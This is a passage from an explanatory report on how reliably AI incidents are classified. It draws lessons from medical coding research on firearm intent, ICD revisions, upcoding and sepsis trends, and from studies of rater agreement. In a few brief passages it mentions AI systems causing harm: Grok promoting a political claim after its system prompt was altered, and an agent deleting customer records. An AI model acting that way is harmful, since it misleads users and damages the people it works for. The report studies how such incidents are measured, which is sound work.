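|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 837 | 66% | 28% |
| Accident | 168 | 88% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 124 | 90% | 7% |
| Legal intervention, such as a police shooting | 43 | 70% | 21% |
| Undetermined | 55 | 5% | 58% |

Hospital coders recorded 234 assaults as accidents but only 8 accidents as assaults. As a result, they counted 432 accidents where the researchers found 168, and only about a third of the shootings they coded as accidents really were accidents. Their codes matched the researchers' decisions for 69% of patients, which gives a kappa of about 0.50. A reader could not tell from either figure that the accident total was more than twice as high as it should have been.

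The default rule is only part of the explanation. The records of 439 assaults contained explicit evidence of assault, such as a robbery, an argument or the word "assailant", but the codes still listed 22% of these as accidents, along with 21% of the assaults that the records clearly described as drive-by shootings. Missing information can't explain these errors.

The problem also predates the rule. Before October 2015, US hospitals used the previous edition of the codes, which made "undetermined" the default. In data from two of the three hospitals, the older codes identified 77% of assaults, better than 66%, but only 38% of the cases they coded as accidents were actually accidents.

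The researchers' decisions are also imperfect evidence. For almost half of the assaults, they inferred intent from circumstances, such as several gunshots or a patient who was walking down the street when the shooting began. Their manual therefore had its own defaults, which favoured assault. Two or more researchers coded 111 of the cases and disagreed on only 6, which is good agreement, but people who share a manual also share its assumptions. The 22% error rate for explicitly described assaults is safer because it depends less on those assumptions.

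### The same charts, read by different staff

Trauma registrars at the same hospitals did much better. Their job is to record detailed information about injuries, including intent. They identified 96% of the assaults, and 93% of the shootings they called accidental really were. The hospitals' ordinary coders code records mainly for billing, and the intent code doesn't affect payment. Miller and colleagues think these coders could also be accurate if, for example, supervisors checked their external-cause codes.

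This is encouraging for AI incidents because it suggests that people can agree on intent when the evidence is good and labeling intent is an important part of their job. But the registrars agreed far less with the researchers on the uncertain cases. Of 46 shootings that the researchers considered undetermined, the registrars classified 26 as assaults. The ordinary coders instead classified most of their undetermined cases as accidents.

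A statewide study found even larger errors. *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes* (Snyder, Ising and Waller, 2024) reviewed 8,584 ambulance records of firearm injuries in North Carolina and linked 3,401 to emergency department visits. The hospital codes identified only 18% of assaults and 22% of self-harm cases. They listed 58% of the linked visits as unintentional, although the researchers classified only 10% of all the ambulance records that way.

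Some of this gap arose because a quarter of the linked hospital visits had no firearm code at all, so they counted as misses for every type of intent. The researchers also relied on the ambulance crews' accounts, which the hospital coders may not have used. The results therefore measure how badly the whole hospital system recorded intent, and probably overstate how often a coder misread a chart.

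Snyder and colleagues conclude that the ambulance crews' own codes were more accurate, and these identified 69% of assaults. But the comparison favours the crews, because the researchers used the crews' codes as part of the evidence to decide intent. Usually only one researcher reviewed each record, so the study can't show how often a second researcher would have agreed.

### Choosing a default

The errors led to proposals to change the default for firearm injuries. The CDC (2024) presented two options for the new default, "assault" and "undetermined", to the committee that maintains the codes. AHIMA, the American association for health records professionals, had already supported assault, arguing that it would fit the ICD's definition of a default. Miller and colleagues also prefer assault because it is the most likely explanation for a gunshot wound.

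Snyder and colleagues object that this would replace one error with another. Assaults made up 68% of the shootings at the three city hospitals but 51% of the ambulance cases across North Carolina. They also worry that inflated assault figures would further stigmatise communities that already suffer disproportionately from gun violence.

If shootings with no stated intent resemble the rest, coding them as assaults by default would be correct for 68% of them in the hospital study and 51% in North Carolina. Coding them as accidents would be correct for only 14% and 10%. Assault is the better guess, but it would still be wrong for about half of the North Carolina cases. Coding them as "undetermined" would add to neither the assault nor the accident total and would show readers how many cases lacked evidence.

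The CDC's 2026 guidelines allow coders to take the intent of a firearm injury from notes by clinicians other than the patient's main provider, which should leave fewer cases without a stated intent. Under the general rule, coders still classify injuries of unknown intent as accidental.

The MIT taxonomy's "Other" option is more cautious, but the classifier rarely uses it. If intent was unclear in 24% of the 988 incidents, the same share as in the CSET set, about 225 have a definite label that the evidence doesn't support. Depending on how many of those the classifier labeled intentional, the share of incidents with good evidence of intent could be from 19% to 42%. The hospital default biases the counts in a known direction, but correcting for the classifier's bias would require checking which label it assigns more often when the reports leave intent unclear.

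### Intended acts and intended outcomes

The MIT definition leaves open whether harm counts as intended when the victim was not the target, but injury coders have an answer. If someone fires at a rival and hits a bystander, the correct code for the bystander's wound is assault. One of the misconceptions Miller and colleagues looked for was that such a wound should be coded as an accident.

Medical examiners follow a similar convention when they classify a death as natural, accidental, suicide, homicide or undetermined. A homicide requires a deliberate act by another person, but not an intent to kill. In a survey published in 1997, Goodin and Hanzlick asked American medical examiners to classify the same short descriptions of deaths. The examiners largely agreed on some of them but were still divided on others. Death from Russian roulette, which some examiners call a suicide and others an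 accident, is a well-known source of dispute because the player pulls the trigger deliberately but may hope to survive.

The player is like a company that releases a hiring tool after a warning that it might be biased. Both act deliberately, know about the danger and may hope that nothing happens. A coder could know every fact about the case and still not know whether that is enough to make the outcome intentional.

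AI incident databases could not simply adopt the bystander rule, which classifies harm by whether the act behind it was deliberate. A shooter who misses still meant to hurt somebody, but a company nearly always releases an AI system deliberately, usually without wanting to hurt anyone. If a deliberate release were enough, coders would have to classify the hiring tool's harm as intentional even if nobody had suspected a problem, and do the same for almost every other failure of a commercial product.

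## How labels drift and what that does to trends

The default rule for injuries of unknown intent affected trends as well as totals. When US hospitals switched to the new edition of the ICD in October 2015, the share of injury stays that Kentucky hospitals coded as unintentional rose from 83.1% to 87.5% in one month.

Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupted time series design*, separated this jump from the ordinary trend. They fitted one straight line to the months before the switch and another to the months after it:

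share in month t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × (1 after the switch, 0 before) + β3 × (months since the switch)

Here β1 is the monthly trend before the switch, β2 is the immediate jump, and β3 is the change in the trend afterwards. The jump was +3.34 percentage points for unintentional injuries and −3.39 points for injuries of undetermined intent, so coders had mostly moved cases from undetermined to unintentional. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition* (Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues, 2021) found the same two shifts among young adults in 12 states, along with a drop in recorded assaults.

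Coding drift is a change over time in how coders apply a label, without a matching change in the events. It can come from revised definitions, new incentives, greater awareness, coders' changing habits, or new kinds of event that fit the old categories badly. The Kentucky jump is easy to spot because it happened in one month, but drift that builds over several years looks like a real trend. This makes it hard to interpret findings such as the MIT tracker's, that the intentional share of AI incidents has risen every year since 2021.

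### Coding the same deaths twice

The United States began using ICD-10 for causes of death in 1999. To find out how much the new edition would change the statistics, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used a large sample of 1996 death certificates coded under both editions. This method is called bridge coding. It produces a comparability ratio for each cause:

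comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10/deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives the final figures, some of which are far from 1.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Deaths under ICD-10 for every 1,000 under ICD-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer disease | 1.5812 | 1,581 |
| Kidney disease | 1.2555 | 1,256 |
| Unintentional injuries | 1.0251 | 1,025 |
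| Homicide | 1.0020 | 1,002 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6974 | 697 |

Fewer deaths were attributed to pneumonia because the rule for choosing between causes changed. A death certificate can list several conditions, and the coder has to select the one that started the events leading to death. Under both editions of the ICD, coders must pass over a condition that is an obvious consequence of another, but ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions. If a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, the coder is now more likely to select the stroke, even though the doctor's wording is the same.

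The MIT entity label also requires a coder to pick one cause from a chain. If the tracker's instructions were changed so that the model labeled the earliest error instead of the last one, the share of incidents attributed to humans would probably rise in the same way, even if the incidents stayed the same.

A researcher comparing 1998 with 1999 multiplies the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* does this for septicaemia, a blood infection, using a ratio of 1.19. Wisconsin recorded about 318 septicaemia deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999, an unadjusted rise of 18%. The adjusted figure for 1998 is 379, which eliminates the rise.

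A ratio measures only the net change. If a new edition moves 100 deaths out of a category and 100 different deaths into it, the ratio is 1.00 even though the category now contains different cases. CDC warns against applying the national ratios to particular age, race or sex groups, whose members may die of a different mix of causes. Countries also cannot safely use one another's ratios. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* attributes the differences between countries to their mix of causes, reporting practices and interpretations of the rules.

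When nobody has coded the same deaths twice, researchers can estimate a ratio from the size of the jump in the yearly figures. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes with a Consistent Solution Across Causes of Death* compares such estimates with bridge-coding results from Canada and Italy. The two methods gave the same direction for each change but different sizes.

Broad categories can stay fairly stable when a classification is revised. When US hospitals and clinics switched to ICD-10-CM in 2015, they used the new codes for 99.8% of diagnoses in the first month. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition to the International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision, Clinical Modification* reports small breaks in 11 of the ICD's broad chapters, but no large ones.

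### When a diagnosis affects payment

People's reasons for using a label can change while its definition stays the same. Since 1983, Medicare, the US health programme for older people, has paid hospitals a set amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* explains that some DRGs come in pairs, one for uncomplicated cases and one for complicated ones. Adding a single secondary diagnosis can move a patient into the complicated group, for which Medicare pays the hospital more.

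In 1981 Simborg coined the term "DRG creep" for "a deliberate and systematic shift" in the cases a hospital reports, made to increase its payments. But reported cases can also become more severe because doctors start recording real complications that they used to leave out. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* therefore uses "upcoding" for the intentional practice and "DRG creep" for the wider drift. The difference matters in a fraud case, but both upcoding and more complete recording make patients look sicker than they used to.

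Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index is DRG Creep?*, measured the drift directly by having 7,887 Medicare charts coded again. They found that about two-thirds of the rise in the average complexity of Medicare's reported cases between 1986 and 1987 was real, and that most of the rest came from more complete coding. In *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (1991), they attributed only half of the next year's 3.3% rise to patients who needed more care. The full 3.3% rise cost Medicare an extra $1.5 billion.

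Recoding charts is expensive, so later researchers have used statistical predictions instead. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, analysed 37.9 million hospital stays in five states. They modelled how hospitals had assigned the highest severity level in 2011, given each patient's age, earlier health, length of stay and other details. They applied the model to later patients to estimate how hospitals would have coded them in 2011.

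Stays at the highest severity level rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. The model predicted a rise of only 13%, to 19.4. Changes in coding could therefore explain up to about two-thirds of the growth, which Crespin and colleagues associate with $14.6 billion in payments in 2019. They call this an upper bound, because patients may have become sicker in ways that the data did not capture.

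But the use of some individual codes rose too fast to be easily explained by sicker patients. Among stays for heart failure and shock, hospitals' use of one code for a specific type of heart failure rose from 2.7% of cases in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019.

The 2015 switch to ICD-10 also made this gradual drift harder to measure. Crespin and colleagues had to restart from a second base year, 2016, and assume that upcoding stayed constant between 2015 and 2016. Their estimate therefore omits any drift between those two years.

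Payment doesn't always have such a large effect. *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* reports a link between higher prices and "complicated" codes, but the link became very small after the researchers allowed for other differences between patients. They found no effect in the last five years of the data.

Awareness is more likely than payment to influence how coders label AI incidents. After a year of stories about deepfake fraud, for example, journalists may investigate more carefully who made a fake video and why. Coders would then find clear evidence of intent in more reports, even if the true share of intentional incidents stayed the same.

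### Sepsis in billing codes and in blood tests

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Studies of billing codes suggested that it was becoming much more common in the United States. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) compared the codes from 2009 to 2014 with a fixed clinical test. A patient met the test if doctors had ordered a blood culture and given several days of new antibiotics, and if the patient showed signs of organ failure at about the same time, such as a doubling of a waste product in the blood.

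The comparison covers 7.8 million hospital stays. Rhee and colleagues also had physicians review 510 full records to see how accurate each method was.

| Measure | Clinical test | Explicit sepsis codes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in sepsis cases | +0.6% (no clear change) | +10.3% |
| Yearly change in the share of patients who died in hospital | −3.3% | −7.0% |
| Yearly change in the share who died or went to a hospice | −1.3% (no clear change) | −4.5% |
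| Share of true cases found | 69.7% | 32.3% |
| Share of flagged cases that were true | 70.4% | 75.2% |

A rise of 10.3% a year adds up to about 63% over five years. In 2009, hospitals gave a sepsis code to 24.9% of the patients who met the clinical test, and in 2014 they gave it to 30.5%, a relative increase of about 22%. That explains only part of the rise, so hospitals must also have given the code to many more patients who did not meet the test. Rhee and colleagues think doctors were recognising more of the less severe cases.

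The milder cases also help explain why treatment seemed to be improving so quickly. Adding patients who were never likely to die lowers the death rate, even if care doesn't improve. Similarly, if coders began to label more minor AI incidents as intentional, intentional incidents would appear to be getting less harmful.

The clinical test missed about three in ten true cases, but its errors probably changed less from year to year. Even a large undercount does not distort the percentage change if the share of cases missed stays constant. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, records showed sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, while explicit codes showed it in only 1.0%. If codes caught a quarter of cases every year, the coded count would still double when sepsis doubled.

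Labels can drift even under a fixed definition if people start collecting more evidence. Rhee and colleagues left the lactate blood test out of their main trend because doctors were ordering it more often every year. When they included it, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year. Company statements, like the one that revealed the change to Grok's system prompt, are a close parallel for AI incidents. If companies published more of them, coders would identify more human causes even if humans caused no more incidents than before.

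Drift can also hide a rise. In Hong Kong, sepsis measured from clinical data increased by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, but explicit sepsis codes showed a fall of 4.0% a year, according to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong Between 2009 and 2018 Using Clinical and Administrative Data*. Researchers therefore cannot correct a trend by assuming that coders have applied labels more broadly over time.

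### Changing habits

*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) shows in detail how a coding threshold moved. It covers 191,695 stays with suspected infection at two Boston hospitals and compares the codes for sudden kidney failure with blood levels of creatinine, which rise when the kidneys fail.

| Kidney failure in patients with suspected infection | 2005 | 2013 |
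|---|---|---|
| Cases per 10,000 hospital stays, from codes | 322 | 547 |
| Cases per 10,000 hospital stays, from creatinine | 354 | 260 |
| Share of clinical cases that received the code | 59.3% | 87.5% |
| Share of coded patients who met the clinical definition | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Average creatinine rise in coded patients (mg/dL) | 1.99 | 1.49 |

Hospitals became much better at coding patients with clear kidney failure, but they also gave the code to more patients with small changes in creatinine. The coded total rose by 70% while the clinical total fell, so the codes alone would have given the wrong direction for the trend.

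Habits and incentives are hard to separate here. In 2007 Medicare tied its payments more closely to severity of illness, and Rhee and colleagues think this encouraged hospitals to document organ failure more fully. They also mention the ordinary wish to describe patients accurately as a possible reason.

A change at one institution can affect a whole set of statistics. In spring 2013, Kentucky's largest hospital for injuries went from recording the external cause in over 95% of cases to recording it in about 50%. That alone lowered the statewide figure by more than five percentage points. Slavova and colleagues treated those three months as a data problem and named staffing changes among coders as one possible cause of such problems. The MIT labels depend even more on a single source, because one model classifies every incident on the tracker.

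### New events in old categories

When COVID-19 appeared, cause-of-death coders had no code for it. The World Health Organization created new codes and a rule against attributing a COVID-19 death to an existing illness such as cancer. Without these, coders could have recorded the deaths as pneumonia, or as the cancer or heart disease that many of the patients already had. *COVID-19 as cause of death* describes a Dutch bridge-coding study that processed the same death certificates in two ways to see how much such coding choices matter.

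Taxonomies of AI incidents face this problem more often because the technology changes so quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the list would make it useful again but break comparisons with earlier years. They consider this an open problem in incident classification.

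AI agents similarly make it hard to choose between "human" and "AI" as the cause. A person sets the goal and grants access to files or accounts, and the agent then chooses its own steps. Coders could defend either label for the deleted customer records. Their choice hardly affects the totals while agent incidents are rare, but it could determine the trend once they are common.

Suppose agent incidents grow from 5% to 40% of a database, and coders always attribute half of all other incidents to AI. If they attribute 90% of agent incidents to AI, the share of all incidents attributed to AI rises from 52% to 66%. If they attribute only 30% of agent incidents to AI, because they usually blame the person who instructed the agent, that share falls from 49% to 42%. Two databases could therefore report opposite trends from the same events, even if each applied its own convention consistently.

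### Changes to the AI taxonomies

The MIT taxonomy has already changed in ways that affect such cases. Slattery and colleagues published a newer wording of its options in March 2026, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* still had an older wording in June 2026.

| Option | Older wording | Newer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: "Other" | Some other reason, or ambiguous | Human-AI interaction, or an ambiguous or unspecified entity |
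| Timing: "Other" | No clearly specified time | Both before and after deployment, or no clearly specified time |

The newer wording lets a coder choose "Other" for the entity when an agent and its user caused the harm together. Under the older wording, a coder who knew exactly what both had done had little reason to choose it. The change to the timing wording could affect how coders classify a flaw that enters during training and harms people after release. If a project switched from the older wording to the newer one, its "Other" totals could rise even if the incidents and the quality of the reports stayed the same.

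The new options also make a rise in "Other" labels harder to interpret, because it could mean that people and AI systems were jointly causing more harm or that news reports had become vaguer.

CSET replaced its first taxonomy. The first version, which the AI Incident Database still displays, had a field for intent and another for causes inside the AI system, such as a failure to handle unusual conditions. The database's charts for the new taxonomy include neither field, so readers cannot use them to extend the earlier figures.

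Even the fields kept in both versions need care when merged. Both have three levels of autonomy with similar meanings, but the most independent systems are labeled "high" in the first version and "level 1" in the second. A researcher who merged the two and assumed that a higher number meant more autonomy would reverse the scale.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify every incident in its tracker with a new model and adapted prompts. The prompt changes it has described concern the EU AI Act risk level, but a different model could still assign different causal labels. Relabelling everything is better than using the new model only for new incidents, which would create an artificial break in the yearly figures. But charts from before and after the update will not be comparable. If the intentional share moves from "about half" to 60%, readers won't know how much of the change comes from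 new incidents and how much from the new model.

The Initiative could measure this with almost no extra work, since reclassification amounts to a bridge-coding study of the whole database. If the old model labelled 500 incidents intentional and the new one labelled 560 from the same set intentional, the comparability ratio would be 1.12. Moves into and out of a category cancel out in the ratio, so a table showing which incidents changed category would be more useful, though neither would show which model was right.

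No published study appears to have measured drift in the causal labels of AI incidents. The nearest thing to evidence is the gap between the two published sets of MIT intent labels, which cover different incidents.

### How changing errors distort a trend

The size of the distortion depends on the coders' sensitivity (Se), here the share of intentional incidents they recognise, and their specificity (Sp), the share of other incidents they correctly leave out. If p is the true intentional share, coders will report

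observed share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first part counts the intentional incidents that coders recognise, and the second counts other incidents that they mislabel as intentional. The table compares a starting year with two possible later years.

| Case | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24% |
| Intentional incidents increase, coding stays the same | 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 45% |
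| Incidents stay the same, coders use the label more readily | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 34% |

If coders' error rates stay constant, they shrink every measured change in a category's share by the same factor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a factor of 0.7, a true rise of 30 percentage points appears as a rise of 21. Constant error rates therefore make a trend look weaker, but they cannot create one, and they reverse it only if the labels are worse than random.

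Changing error rates can create the appearance of a trend where none exists. In the last row, the observed share of intentional incidents rises by 10 points while the true share stays at 20%. The fall in specificity adds 8 of those points, because four-fifths of the incidents are not intentional and any of them could be mislabelled as intentional. The improvement in sensitivity adds the other 2.

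Regular agreement studies might not reveal such a shift. Suppose the true share is 50% and two coders make independent errors. If both coders move from the first pair of error rates to the second, they apply the label more readily and the observed share rises from 45% to 55%, but they still agree with each other on 75% of incidents. To detect the shift, researchers would have to give today's coders a sample of old incidents without showing them the original labels.

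Using the same model for every year keeps the coder constant, but error rates can still change with the mix of incidents. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of intentional deepfake incidents and 50% of other intentional incidents. If deepfakes grow from 20% to 80% of intentional incidents, the model's overall sensitivity rises from 59% to 86%. Deepfake incidents have grown sharply on the tracker, so reported intentional incidents have probably risen too, but the labels may overstate the increase.

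### Correcting the observed share

Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards to the true share, using a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (observed share + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

For the starting year, this gives (0.24 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.20, which is correct. For the year in which coders used the label more readily, it gives (0.34 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.20 again.

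The correction needs error rates for each period. If researchers applied the starting year's rates to the later observed share of 34%, they would get (0.34 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7, or about 34%, and report a rise from 20% to 34%. That is larger than the false rise in the uncorrected figures.

The error rates are also uncertain. Suppose researchers check 100 incidents against independent evidence and find that 80 were not intentional. If coders classified 72 of those 80 correctly, specificity is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 82% to 95%. Even if sensitivity were known to be 80%, an observed 24% share of intentional incidents could correspond to a true share from 9% to 25%.

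Researchers would need a larger table of error rates for the MIT labels, because each label has three options and a coder can confuse any pair of them. Nobody has published such a table, and the June 2026 pilot was too small to produce one.

Even when researchers don't know the error rates, they can test how much a finding depends on them. The tracker classifies 2% of incidents as pre-deployment. If its model gave that label to only one in five true cases and to no other incidents, the real share would be 10%. If the model gave the label to every true case but also to 1% of the other incidents, the real share would be about 1%.

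## What makes coders agree more

Correcting a total doesn't show which incidents were mislabeled, so a regulator who wants to study individual cases needs coders who agree about them. Clearer written rules are the easiest thing to try.

### A rulebook for entity and intent

The MIT definitions leave coders to decide whose act counts, when to judge it, how to classify foreseen harm, and when to choose "Other". A short rulebook could settle these points as follows.

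| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What was the harm? | Before choosing any label, write one sentence saying who was harmed and how. |
| Whose act counts? | Choose "human" if a person used the system to do harm, gave it an instruction that already contained the problem, or released it or kept it running despite knowing about the specific fault. Otherwise choose "AI". |
| Whose expectations count? | Consider only the people who controlled the system or gave it instructions, never the software. |
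| At what time? | Judge what those people knew when they acted, and ignore what they learned later. |
| What about foreseen harm? | Choose "intentional" if they knew the harm was likely, even if they didn't want it. Knowing that it was possible is not enough. |
| What if the reports don't say? | Choose "AI" or "unintentional", and mark the label "assumed". |
| When is "Other" right? | Use it when the reports conflict about a fact that one of these rules depends on. |

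These rules are conventions, and another project could reasonably choose different ones. The "assumed" mark, which resembles GMF's "potential", lets researchers count the labels with and without the guesses. Without it, the rule for reports that lack the relevant information would inflate the counts in two categories, much as the American hospital default inflated the count of accidents.

Grok's remarks about an alleged white genocide in South Africa are a good test case. Coders who know that the system prompt was changed will choose "human" as the cause, because the problem was already in the instruction.

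Intent is harder to code. Suppose one coder writes that Grok raised the topic with users who had asked about something else. The company's account doesn't show whether the person who changed the prompt expected that, so the coder chooses "unintentional" and marks the label as assumed. A second coder writes that Grok promoted a political claim. The new prompt included an instruction to give a particular response on that topic, so this coder chooses "intentional".

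The two coders now agree on what "intentional" means but disagree about how to describe the harm. An editor could prevent that disagreement by writing one description of the harm for both coders. But every label would then depend on the editor's wording, just as the Dutch hospital committee's verdicts seemed to depend on which specialist presented the case.

### Whether rules work for people who didn't write them

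Doctors have tested a similar rulebook for suspected drug reactions. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) describes a flowchart of questions that lead to one of four categories, from "unlikely" to "definite". The seven investigators built it because they had to answer "unknown" too often on the Naranjo questionnaire.

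Their first version of the flowchart had a kappa of 0.51 on 20 cases, but 85% of the ratings were "definite", which they considered far too many. They revised the questions and tested them on 20 new cases. Kappa fell to 0.27 for the ten children and 0.13 for the ten adults, although such small samples could easily mislead. After another revision, kappa was 0.48 on 40 cases used to design the flowchart and 0.60 on 40 new ones. The Naranjo questionnaire had kappas of 0.45 and 0.44 on the same two sets.

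The improvement did not carry over to a different team. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four experienced raters in Cape Town assessed 48 cases. For each case, two randomly chosen raters used the flowchart and the other two used the looser WHO-UMC categories. The flowchart pairs agreed on 22 cases (kappa 0.27), and the WHO-UMC pairs agreed on 34 (kappa 0.61).

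Mouton and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to two questions. The first was how likely it was that something other than the drug had caused the problem, and clinicians answered "low" much more often than pharmacists did. On the second, one pharmacist gave seven of the nine positive answers. The raters were also unsure what to do when the patient had died or when a second drug might have contributed, because the flowchart had no instructions for combinations of drugs.

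Coders can find it harder to agree when they have to answer a long chain of questions. If two coders agree on each of four questions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will give the same answers to all four in only 66% of cases. Different answers can still lead to the same label, but in Cape Town this happened in only two cases.

The high kappa for Microsoft's service incidents is only limited evidence that rulebooks help coders agree. Ranganathan and colleagues did not publish their raters' agreement on the draft rulebook, so nobody can tell how much revising it helped.

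### Training and practice

Training can make coders agree much more. In *Effect of standardized training*, inexperienced raters learned to judge flaws in clinical trials. Kappa within pairs ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 after a standard course, but only from 0.00 to 0.38 after minimal training. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, training raised the reliability of ratings of doctors' teaching from 0.04 to 0.64.

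Agreement has improved less in patient-safety classification, partly because it was already fairly high. *Can nonclinicians classify medication discrepancies as accurately as clinical pharmacists?* compares research assistants with a pharmacist during training and in their later work. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* reports two tests, a year apart, of pharmacists who classified prescribing errors. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* covers reviewers of surgical deaths before and after their form was revised.

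| What coders classified | Change between tests | Earlier agreement | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication discrepancies | Training completed | α 0.73 | α 0.81 |
| Types of prescribing error | A year of practice | κ at least 0.77 | κ at least 0.95 |
| Non-technical errors before surgical deaths | Revised form | κ 0.64 overall | κ 0.69 overall |

Easier cases in the later test could explain some of these gains. The revised surgical form also lowered agreement on one item, the surgical team's awareness of the situation, from a kappa of 0.89 to 0.79.

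In the medication study, alpha for "Other" was only 0.31, even after training. In the disputed cases, the pharmacist chose "Other" and the assistants chose "omission", so the assistants were fitting unusual cases into a familiar category. AI incident coders could do the same with "AI" or "human" unless their training includes examples that belong in "Other".

Training seems to help less with causes. The two expert teams in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* had a manual, a standard form and training, but kappa between them was only 0.19 on whether a drug had caused the harm. It was 0.85 on severity, which they rated on a scale with explicit criteria for each type of event. Criteria can specify what counts as a severe rash, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the patient would have had the rash without the drug.

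*What's in a Number* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its 11 reviewers, who judged why nursing home residents had gone to hospital, agreed 94% of the time on whether inadequate treatment had contributed. But the test covered only five records, and the 94% includes agreement by chance. The reviewers had also trained in person for a day and a half beforehand. That is more than 16 working days across the group, not counting time spent on practice records at home.

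Some projects exclude coders who disagree too often. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) quotes a protocol that required each coder to reach a kappa of 0.8 with a researcher, and moved those who couldn't to other work. This excludes careless coders, but also careful ones who read the definitions differently from the researcher. The remaining coders may agree well even if the definitions are ambiguous, so a project should publish how many people failed the test.

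### Adding more coders

Averaging several people's ratings makes the result more reliable because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

R = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one coder's ratings, k is the number of coders, and R is the reliability of their average. If r is 0.4, 40% of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between incidents and 60% from error. Averaging four coders' ratings divides the variation from error by four, from 60 to 15, while the variation from real differences stays at 40, so R is 40/(40 + 15), or 0.73.

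| Coders averaged | Reliability if one coder's is 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

Each additional coder adds as much work as the one before but improves reliability less. Very unreliable judgments therefore need an impractical number of coders. In the Canadian ratings of preventable deaths, one physician's reliability was 0.14, and it would take 25 physicians to reach 0.80.

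The formula assumes that the coders are equally reliable, rate the same thing, and make independent errors. Adding coders won't remove an error they all share.

It also assumes that averaging makes sense, as it would for scores on the six-point scale of evidence. Single-choice labels such as "AI" and "human" can't be averaged, so they need a majority vote, and three coders may each choose a different option, leaving no majority.

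When coders choose independently between two labels, a majority vote is more accurate than a single coder only if each coder is right more than half the time. If three coders are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if misleading reports reduce each coder's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time with three coders and 27% with nine.

Forster and colleagues estimate that agreement between two physicians is never enough to make an adverse event at least 95% likely, and that with ten reviewers, six must say yes. These numbers are minimums because the estimates assume that reviewers make errors independently.

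### What discussion does to agreement

After two coders discuss a case, their labels no longer show what each would have chosen alone. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients with severely abnormal laboratory results, such as dangerously low potassium. They rated each case alone, discussed it with a partner and then rated it again. The researchers compared partners' ratings with each other and with those of physicians from other pairs.

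| Reliability of the rating | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem, within pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the problem, across pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, within pairs | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, across pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Different pairs hardly moved closer together after discussion, though they should have if discussion had led them towards the right answer. Partners agreed more than strangers even before they discussed a case, probably because they had learned each other's habits from earlier cases. AI incident coders who meet every week could therefore start to give the same "independent" labels without applying the definitions as an outsider would.

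Research on scientific peer review has found a similar pattern. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies in which discussion increased agreement within groups of reviewers but did not increase, and often reduced, agreement between groups. The trial tested whether reviewers follow the first speaker. For 1,544 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, the researchers asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion. They found no evidence that the choice of opening reviewer affected which papers the conference accepted, so something else probably makes groups diverge.

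Discussion still helps coders catch plain mistakes. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* (Beher, Treml and Wintle, 2025), five raters classified 21 papers on conservation and had to support disputed labels with evidence from the text. Mistakes such as overlooked passages caused more disagreements than differences of interpretation did, and discussion resolved most of them. But discussing the first paper took over three hours, and later ones took about an hour each, even after the raters had corrected obvious errors in advance. The study had no second group to test whether other people would have settled on the same labels.

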